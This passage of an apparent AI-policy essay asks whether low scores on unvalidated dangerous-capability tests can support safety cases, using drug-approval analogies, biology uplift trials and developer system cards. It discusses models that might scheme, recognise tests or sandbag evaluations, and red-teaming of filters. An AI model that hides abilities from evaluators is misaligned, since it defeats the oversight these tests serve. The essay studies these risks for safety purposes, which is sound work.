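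*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. Patients got early access to important drugs for HIV and leukaemia, but many companies were slow to finish their trials. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Congress then let the FDA require a trial to be under way before approval and withdraw drugs faster, and it made companies report progress every 180 days. According to the medical journal AJMC, many confirmatory trials themselves rely heavily on surrogates, so the objection about proxies applies to medicine too.

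A heart drug trial shows how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

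Extra heartbeats did predict death among patients in general, but it was a mistake to infer that a drug that reduced them would also reduce deaths. A developer could make the same mistake by removing virology papers from a model's training data and treating the resulting drop in its virology score as proof that the model had become safer. Even if higher scores indicate greater danger among ordinary models, removing the papers might lower the score without making the model less useful to someone who can give it the papers.

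Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that either of the two relationships can hold without the other. Schultzberg works at Spotify and writes about product changes, not weapons. To know whether changes in a test score predict changes in the real outcome, a company needs to have measured both for many past product changes, and Schultzberg's running example assumes 200. In real data from 183 headline experiments on the website Upworthy, the link was so weak that the decision rule required a live trial for every change. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public uplift studies, so AI developers have far too little data for such a rule.

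CAST also shows how people can apply a trial's result too broadly. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its findings to heart conditions the trial had not studied. A trial of undergraduates using one AI model likewise gives limited information about trained biologists or the next model.

### A matching rule for AI tests

An AI version of accelerated approval would let a developer rely provisionally on an unvalidated test. The developer would first have to give a strong reason why a model that fails the test can't cause the harm, for example that every known route to the harm includes the tested step. An outside red team would then have to work for a reasonable time with a version of the model without safeguards and find nothing of concern.

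A confirmatory uplift trial would also have to be under way before release. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) generally counts a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making enough progress to meet it and has begun enrolling patients. An AI rule could borrow all three conditions and add a registered pass mark. If the trial found worrying uplift or fell far behind schedule, the developer would have to add the safeguards that a capable model needs or withdraw the model. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so the trial should finish before the weights are published.

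Drug companies can spend three years on a confirmatory trial because the drug stays the same. An AI developer may have replaced its model before a trial of even a few months ends. The trial would therefore be more useful for validating the test than for clearing one model. Researchers could include several models with different scores and measure how uplift changes as scores rise. Developers could then rely on the test for later models until training methods changed substantially.

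Schultzberg identifies another problem with such rules. Once a company releases everything that passes a test without measuring the outcome, it can no longer tell whether the test still works. The remedy is to run full trials on a random sample of the passing cases. AI developers would therefore occasionally run uplift trials on models with low scores, although they have more reason to study the models that worry them.

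The FDA accepts the uncertainty of accelerated approval because the patients are seriously ill and have few other treatments. The case for releasing a new AI model early is rarely as strong, and most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have used the model. An AI rule should therefore be stricter than accelerated approval during the trial. A developer could release the model with filters against biological misuse, and remove them only if the trial showed that uplift was below the registered limit.

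## Giving the score no weight as evidence of inability

Reviewers who ask for red-teaming or a trial still let a low score count once they have that other evidence. The strictest reviewers might treat a high score on an unvalidated proxy as a reason for concern, but they would never count a low score toward clearing a model. The writers who come closest to this position have different reasons for it, and most of them leave developers some way to make the score count.

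### High scores presented as safe

Until May 2025, the leading developers said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, recalls arguing at the time that the companies' test reports did not support this claim. The argument, which Stein-Perlman set out that June, was that many of the scores were high and the developers had not explained why such scores indicated safety.

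OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain how it knew that o3 fell short or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores beside them. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

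The hacking results raised the same problem. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have worried it. For one set of three practice networks, Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Google DeepMind's hacking scores looked low, but the company gave no pass marks.

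Stein-Perlman also suspected that the developers' tests were not drawing out their models' full abilities. Anthropic scored an earlier Claude model at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, where METR had scored it at 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

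Most of these complaints concern high scores that developers explained away, so they are little help in deciding how to treat low ones. A developer could answer many of them by publishing its pass marks and its reasons, which Stein-Perlman thought should be easy. The complaints justify ignoring unexplained scores, but the strict view would ignore explained scores too.

### Assumptions that developers would have to justify

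In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the assumptions behind any claim that a test shows a model to be safe. For an existing model, these are the familiar ones about routes to harm, necessary steps and elicitation. Claims about future models need seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to catch them.

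Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Without a justification, they write, "evaluations should not be used to argue that AI systems are safe". A good result therefore could not clear a model by itself, but regulation could halt development if a test revealed too much danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

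They think a developer might be able to justify the proxy when the worry is that people will misuse a model, provided the developer's experts understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might cause harm in a way no human would, one that requires none of the tested skills. A biology test concerns misuse, so a developer could justify giving it some weight by showing that the tested step is necessary for harm, even if nobody had compared scores with outcomes.

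Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic in their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that tests establish only a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools. In their example, Project Zero's supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one common type of software weakness from 5 to 71 per cent. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing skill from material a user gives it.

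They conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do or reliably predict what the next one will do, though regulators want to know both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise judges current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes it as widely accepted that tests show only the minimum a model can do, and argues that any case for inability based only on behaviour must assume that the model cooperates with the test.

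Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless make an exception for misuse. Evaluators don't need to find the model's limit if they can get more out of it than any attacker could. In principle they can, because they can fine-tune the model and test a version without safeguards. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

### Eleven objections to one inability argument

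Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse an inability argument and came close to discarding it. They imagined a firm called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people, and asked whether it could safely let a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software. The danger they studied was scheming. To address harm through that software, their draft safety case relied on physical limits on the robots, checks on the code, and Google DeepMind's argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme.

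Barrett and colleagues list 18 objections to the draft, 11 of which target the inability argument. They rate three of these as highly severe. The first is that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The second is that the evidence on stealth and the evidence on awareness come from the same kind of proxy test, so they are not independent. The third is that the tools and memory available in real use might give the model stealth that it lacked when tested. They note that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument standing alone but are less serious in a case that also relies on controls. They see "a strong case for removing" the inability argument.

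Several of the objections overlap, so their number is a poor measure of their force. Barrett and Bloomfield also took part in the outside review of DeepMind's case, so the two critiques are not independent. More importantly, the other legs had no evidence behind them yet. Barrett and colleagues mark every item of evidence for the code checks as still to be gathered, and they know of no standard precedent for one of the checks. Without the inability leg, the imaginary firm RobotCorp would rely entirely on untested controls to keep the chance of this kind of harm below 1 in 40,000 over three months. They dealt with this by changing the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to pay for more work on the controls, leaving deployment for later. A strict reviewer would approve of the change, because an untested control doesn't justify releasing a model any more than an unvalidated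 test score does.

### Why a low score must count for something

As a claim about what to believe, the strict view is inconsistent. If a high score makes danger more likely, a low score must make it less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the rules of probability. Before a test, the current estimate must equal the average of the estimates that could follow it, weighted by how likely each result is:

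P(capable) = P(capable, if high) × P(high) + P(capable, if low) × P(low)

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being capable and a 30 per cent chance of scoring high, and a high score would raise the chance that it is capable to 40 per cent. Of 1,000 such models, about 200 are capable and 300 score high. Of the high scorers, 120 are capable, which leaves 80 capable models among the 700 low scorers, or about 11 per cent. A reviewer who insists that a low score leaves the chance at 20 per cent must believe that 140 of those 700 are capable, which would bring the total to 260 capable models instead of 200.

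Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches supposedly pretend to be good. A reviewer would reason the same way if they treated a high score as a sign of danger and every low score as a sign that the model is hiding something. A suspiciously low score can be alarming, but then ordinary low scores must be more reassuring.

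A pass and a failure need not be equally informative. Suppose that only one capable model in ten passes a test, and no incapable model ever does. A pass is then conclusive, but a failure lowers the chance of capability only from 20 to 18.4 per cent. People who speak of lower bounds seem to have this situation in mind, and here they are nearly right to ignore a failure. But it requires elicitation so poor that nine capable models in ten fail.

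Passing an unvalidated proxy test proves only that the model can do the test task, so a high score is uncertain evidence of danger for the same reason that a low score is uncertain evidence of safety. If scores have nothing to do with the harm, a low score deserves no weight, but a high score is then no cause for alarm.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case gave its tests some weight. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they asked whether the results were more likely if the company's claims were true than if they were false. For the claim that the model lacked the relevant stealth in real use, they chose "weak confirmation", one step above neutral on their scale.

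### Keeping the score out of the safety case

The strict view makes more sense as a rule about what a safety case may contain. A reviewer could believe that a low score makes danger slightly less likely and still refuse to let a developer rely on the score. Courts also sometimes exclude evidence that has some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* cite Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value.

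Risinger (2010) argues in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion, and Evidentiary Reform* that an inquiry needs rules limiting what counts as evidence when it leads to an official decision that will benefit some people and harm others, and the interested parties supply the evidence. Someone privately investigating the Kennedy assassination, by contrast, may consider anything, even messages from a Ouija board. Safety cases meet both conditions, since the developer profits from release, picks the tests and writes the argument.

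A low score can lose most of its value as evidence when the developer chooses which tests to report. In the earlier invented example, a test had an even chance of tracking the harm, and a low score cut the chance that the model was capable from 20 to 8.7 per cent. A developer might instead run five such tests, whose results are independent once the model's ability is fixed, and report only one on which the model did badly. A capable model would produce at least one low score about 80 per cent of the time, and an incapable model almost always would, so the reported score should lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent. A reviewer who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell which figure to use. Registering the tests in advance would remove this particular problem without excluding the score.

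Registration would not reveal how wrong the test is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. Risinger discusses evidence whose value is "entirely unknown" to the person judging it, and would call it irrelevant. He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Craig Callen, in which someone dies of a gunshot wound, nobody finds a bullet, and the accused works with extremely cold substances. Most people would see no connection between the work and the death, but the work becomes relevant if there is reason to think that a bullet of frozen gas could kill and then turn to vapour. For an AI test, comparing its results with realistic outcomes would supply the missing connection.

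The analogy with courts is weaker in other ways. One reason judges exclude evidence is that jurors might give it too much weight, whereas specialists reviewing a safety case should be able to discount a doubtful score. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid testing if a high score brings extra burdens and a low score brings no benefit. Regulators would therefore have to make testing compulsory. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even when they can't justify the assumptions, because the results are still useful.

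### Which models the rule would affect

The rule would make little difference to very weak models. Under the earlier decision rule, safeguards were worth adding when the chance of a capability exceeded 2 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent chance before testing doesn't need them, whether or not its low score counts. With the test that has an even chance of tracking the harm, counting a low score changes the decision only for models that start between 2 and about 5 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, the range extends to about 16 per cent. Excluding the score matters little when a test is very doubtful, and a good deal more when the test is probably sound but unchecked.

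A developer would still have to defend its starting estimate without using the excluded scores. It could point to the small amount of computing power used in training, or to similar models that people have used widely without known harm. The reviewer would need to ask what makes the models similar, because a developer that judges similarity by benchmark scores is still relying on the excluded scores.

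Small developers would find the rule harder to follow because they are less able to pay for a large laboratory trial. Even paper reviews are slow. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's published case needed about four person-months for a single round. Several developers could share the cost of a trial that validates a test for all of them. Developers that publish their weights would be in a worse position, because users can remove a published model's safeguards. If such a model started above the line, only realistic evidence of inability could clear it.

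For most other models above the line, the developer would have to rely on safeguards, showing that filters stop dangerous answers and that security stops thieves from taking the weights. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman found the evidence for both uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters worked, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI had not explained what its filters were. xAI's model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, although Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose. Stein-Perlman also thought xAI's claims about its security very implausible. Excluding low scores would have made these companies rely more on poorly supported claims.

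The strict reviewer's main objection also applies to tests of safeguards. When a red team fails to get past a filter, that shows only that this team couldn't do it, and a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed. A reviewer who rejects every failure to find a danger would have to reject this one too, and could then hardly clear any capable model. The best reply is that red-teamers attack the same filter that criminals would face, while a virology quiz is several steps away from a weapon. That is a good reason to give the filter test more weight, but it depends on comparing the strength of the two kinds of evidence, and a reviewer who gives all such evidence zero weight can't make that comparison.

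The rule would also hurt firms that build products on other companies' models. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's case assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer like RobotCorp doesn't get when it buys access to the model. An argument that the model can't cause the harm, however it is overseen, would remain valid wherever the customer used it. Without that argument, each customer has to design and test its own controls. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will no longer work for the most capable systems. The rule would therefore hurt customers using weaker models most, because the argument is more likely to be true of those models.

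## What happened when test scores were compared with realistic outcomes

Which of these five views is most sensible depends largely on whether test scores overstate or understate what people can do with a model's help, and by how much. Researchers have started to measure this with uplift trials, mostly in biology. In the largest laboratory trial so far, access to models that had outscored experts on written tests made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work.

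### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran that trial at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a virus inside cells and measure the RNA in a sample. The virus was a kind not known to cause disease. The middle three tasks were the core of the trial.

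The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

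The team had chosen these models for their results on several tests, including SecureBio's virology test and ProtocolQA. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI therefore succeeded 0.79 times as often (risk ratio 0.79, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to success rates with AI of about 1.6 to 17 per cent. The result is compatible with models that seriously hinder novices and with models that let about two and a half times as many of them finish. It is hard to reconcile with a fivefold gain, the level that Anthropic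 had associated with significant additional risk in its planning trial.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated afterwards that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

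### Signs of a smaller benefit

More people completed the cell culture task, so it gives better evidence of whether AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 per cent standard. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and met the standard. But that comparison excludes people after random assignment, so it is less reliable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which made it more likely that one would show a gap by chance.

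To get more out of the small numbers, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks as a sequence, the estimate was 1.32, well above the raw ratio of 0.79, because the model also uses results from the tasks that more people completed. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it depends on AI's effects on different tasks being related.

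There is some reason to doubt that test scores and realistic outcomes are closely related. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for joining DNA. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

The clearest difference between the groups was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of joining DNA. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that extra progress into success, but the trial does not show how often.

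The trial could make real attacks look easier or harder than they are. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA work, so real projects would be harder. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and more practised users might have got better help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

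### How far experts misjudged the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results before they were known. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while the superforecasters' medians were 8 and 16 per cent.

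These groups were small, so the size of the differences between them is uncertain, although their order appears robust. The overall error matters for unvalidated tests because a test with only face validity depends on experts to judge what a score means in practice. The experts knew the subject well and still expected far too much from models with high scores. They might be equally wrong about models with low scores, and could then underestimate how dangerous those models are.

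### Why the result may not hold for newer models

The trial's results reflect the models available in mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, but the trial ended on 22 August, so neither model could affect much of the work. METR counts four leading models released during the trial.

Later models may also lack the weakness that held participants back. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a benchmark that includes having an AI agent divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could make and join. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, made no mistakes on this task in any run. Novices using Opus 4.6 might still fail in the laboratory, but the wrong sequences that Hong and colleagues saw in 2025 are weak evidence that they would.

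Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked them to predict the outcome of a repeat trial. The median prediction for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. The forecasters expected slow progress, but they had been badly wrong about the first trial, and only another trial can show whether they are right this time. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but Righetti thinks later ones could be faster.

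### Large gains on written work

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices worked with models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, from much the same generation as those Hong and colleagues used. The others had only the internet. AI raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

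On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. AI made no significant difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Participants had already received the key scientific paper for that problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it supplied most of what a model could add. The amount of uplift therefore depends on people's other resources as well as on the model.

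*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls these two trials the most rigorous empirical studies so far of AI's biological risk. The contrast between them is the best evidence that written tests can exaggerate practical help. A threefold gain like the one on the written test would fall outside the laboratory trial's confidence interval, which has an upper limit of 2.62. The comparison is loose, though, because the two trials used different people and tasks.

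Some of the exaggeration arises before any lab work begins. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, but novices who could use the models scored only 25.3 per cent. The novices either failed to get good advice from the models or did not believe it. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. If so, a high score could overstate how much a model helps novices and still be a fair guide to how much it helps trained biologists.

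### Smaller laboratory studies and the missing experts

Two other sources suggest that AI helps more with laboratory work, but their evidence is weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was a pilot study of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. They had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The study's staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

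The other source is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. Besides the study of written protocols that CSIS cites, it mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, though it gives no success rates. In those studies, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and did not find it. More determined participants may both use a model more and succeed more often, so neither finding shows that extra use helps.

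SecureBio instead removed most of the manual work. Its researchers asked o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that had done well on the DNA benchmark, to write programs for a laboratory robot. A human assistant gave the model photographs and passed on error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. This is one of the few cases in which the same model has both a test score and a matching laboratory result. Three runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that works only 37 per cent of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in twenty tries. But they do show that a model can help assemble DNA without teaching anyone a manual skill, which a trial that measures only how well novices work by hand would miss.

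All the published laboratory trials described here used novices. The written planning exercises that developers report in their system cards sometimes include trained biologists, but they don't test whether participants can carry out their plans. METR calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because recruiting teams of experts is harder and success at new research is difficult to define. The lack of expert trials is a serious gap. SecureBio predicts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack will probably be people who could almost have done it already, rather than complete novices, and the trial with 153 novices provides little reassurance about them.

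### Hacking

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model's skill can turn into harm more directly in hacking, because the model can find a weakness, write the attack and run it without anyone working by hand. Even so, the published evidence shows a similar gap between simple tests and longer, more realistic work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the research organisation RAND in which half of the 157 participants were given AI tools. On the easiest of three practice attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically skilled people. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had requests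 refused, so the trial may understate what a model without safeguards could do. UK AISI saw a comparable pattern when models worked alone. By late 2025 the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, but they rarely managed two of the first three stages of a longer attack on a practice network.

### From practical help to actual risk

Even a perfect laboratory trial would not measure risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers, focusing on the gap between what the tests measure and anything that could serve as an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, also asks what work remains to connect the two.

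The forecasting study gives a rough idea of the size of the second part of that distance. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success at the core tasks from 5 to 25 per cent. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to little more than double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the disease. These estimates are opinions from people who had misjudged the first trial, and learning its actual result changed them only a little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

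Test scores can also overstate a model's real skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), another review, warns that some tests based on genetic sequences can be solved with simple statistics such as sequence length, so a model could score well with hardly any understanding of biology. The review recommends checking that models still perform well when such shortcuts no longer work.

### False alarms and misses

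Most of this evidence concerns false alarms, in which a model scores high but gives little real help. An inability argument fails because of misses, in which a model scores low but could give real help. Evidence about false alarms can leave the rate of misses completely unknown.

Suppose that 40 of 100 models score high on a test and 60 score low. Here are two invented possibilities:

| | High scorers that give real help | Low scorers that give real help |
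|---|---|---|
| No misses | 10 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Some misses | 10 of 40 | 6 of 60 |

In both cases, researchers who ran trials only on the high scorers would correctly conclude that three-quarters of the high scores were false alarms. But in the second case, a developer that cleared every low scorer would be wrong about one in ten of them.

The laboratory trial does offer some indirect support for the permissive view. If models that beat experts on a test still can't help most novices complete the work, the test is probably easier than the work, as the permissive view requires. A model that fails the test should then be even less useful. But this holds only if useful help depends on the skill being tested. Cell culture, where AI seemed to help most, mainly required clear instructions for a routine procedure. An older model that does badly on hard virology questions might give those instructions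 just as well. Hong and colleagues could not test this because they chose only models with high scores.

The other trials described here have the same limitation. They used leading models, and none was designed to test whether a low-scoring model could help people in practice. SecureBio picked its model for the robot experiment because it had scored well. To validate its scoring, UK AISI had some AI-written protocols tried in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible. To find out whether its scoring misses feasible protocols, it would also have to try some that it had scored as infeasible.

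The studies contain a few clues about whether models with low test scores can still be dangerous, and one supports treating low scores as evidence of low risk. UK AISI found that 2025 models struggled to design a complete plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, and Hong and colleagues found that models gave novices the poorest help with joining DNA. Here, poor test performance coincided with poor help for novices, though the two tasks were not the same.

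A second clue goes the other way, because judging the models by their own scores would have understated what people could do with them. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent and the average model 10.7 per cent. But the size of the gap is doubtful, because some participants had found questions from this exam posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

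Testers have looked more often for low scores caused by poor elicitation. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools of one leading model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The institute concluded that its tests may understate what models can do. It has also searched for sandbagging, but as of December 2025 it had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted during its tests. Both lines of work compare test results with each other, so they can show that a score was too low for the model, but not whether a model with an accurately measured low score can still give real help in a laboratory.

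Researchers could look for that directly by adding a group with a low-scoring model to the next large trial. METR notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap the size of the one in cell culture, a trial would need roughly 200 people in each group, compared with about 77 in 2025.

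A cheaper method uses records from past trials. SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that match where a model helped participants and where it failed to. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to predict whether a vaccine protects people. To check whether benchmarks underrate some models, researchers could give older, low-scoring models the questions that successful participants asked. If those models answered equally well, their low scores would be poor evidence that they could not help.

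## How AI developers use these tests in their safety reports

AI developers explain most of their release decisions in system cards. In their 2026 cards, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer argue that their best models are too weak to help a novice with a known biological weapon. The models score far above human experts on the relevant tests, so both companies treat them as capable of giving that help and rely on safeguards. Both companies still place the models below a higher threshold for biology. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and the company now relies more on expert opinion than on automated scores to argue that its models fall below it.

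### Anthropic stops sorting tests into "rule in" and "rule out"

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards attached to a threshold, as it did for Claude Opus 4, so it emphasised whether a given test could rule a capability in or out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, was the first under version 3.0 of the policy, which dates from February 2026. Under this version, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more emphasis on the overall risk, based on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and which safeguards are in place. If the safeguards keep the risk low, Anthropic may say less about whether the model crossed the threshold.

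This approach suits tests with an uncertain link to harm, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single score. It also makes the company's reasoning harder to check. An outsider can compare a score with a published rule-out threshold, but can't easily tell whether Anthropic weighed a dozen kinds of evidence correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that it increasingly relies on subjective judgements. Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective tests, leaving the company with noisy performance trends and staff reports that may be unreliable.

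Anthropic used to give models a set of AI research tasks and treat failure as evidence that a model lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research. Mythos Preview then beat the top human-performance mark on every task. On one, which involves making low-level code run faster, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, and the model achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer showed that a model lacked those skills, and kept them only to compare models.

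For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic argued instead that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers after extensive internal use, and that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, it had relied on the fact that a more capable model had already fallen short of the threshold. That is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker ones.

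### Testing Mythos Preview for help with weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed it, but applied the matching safeguards. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. In April 2026, a model would cross it by significantly helping threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview fell short of it.

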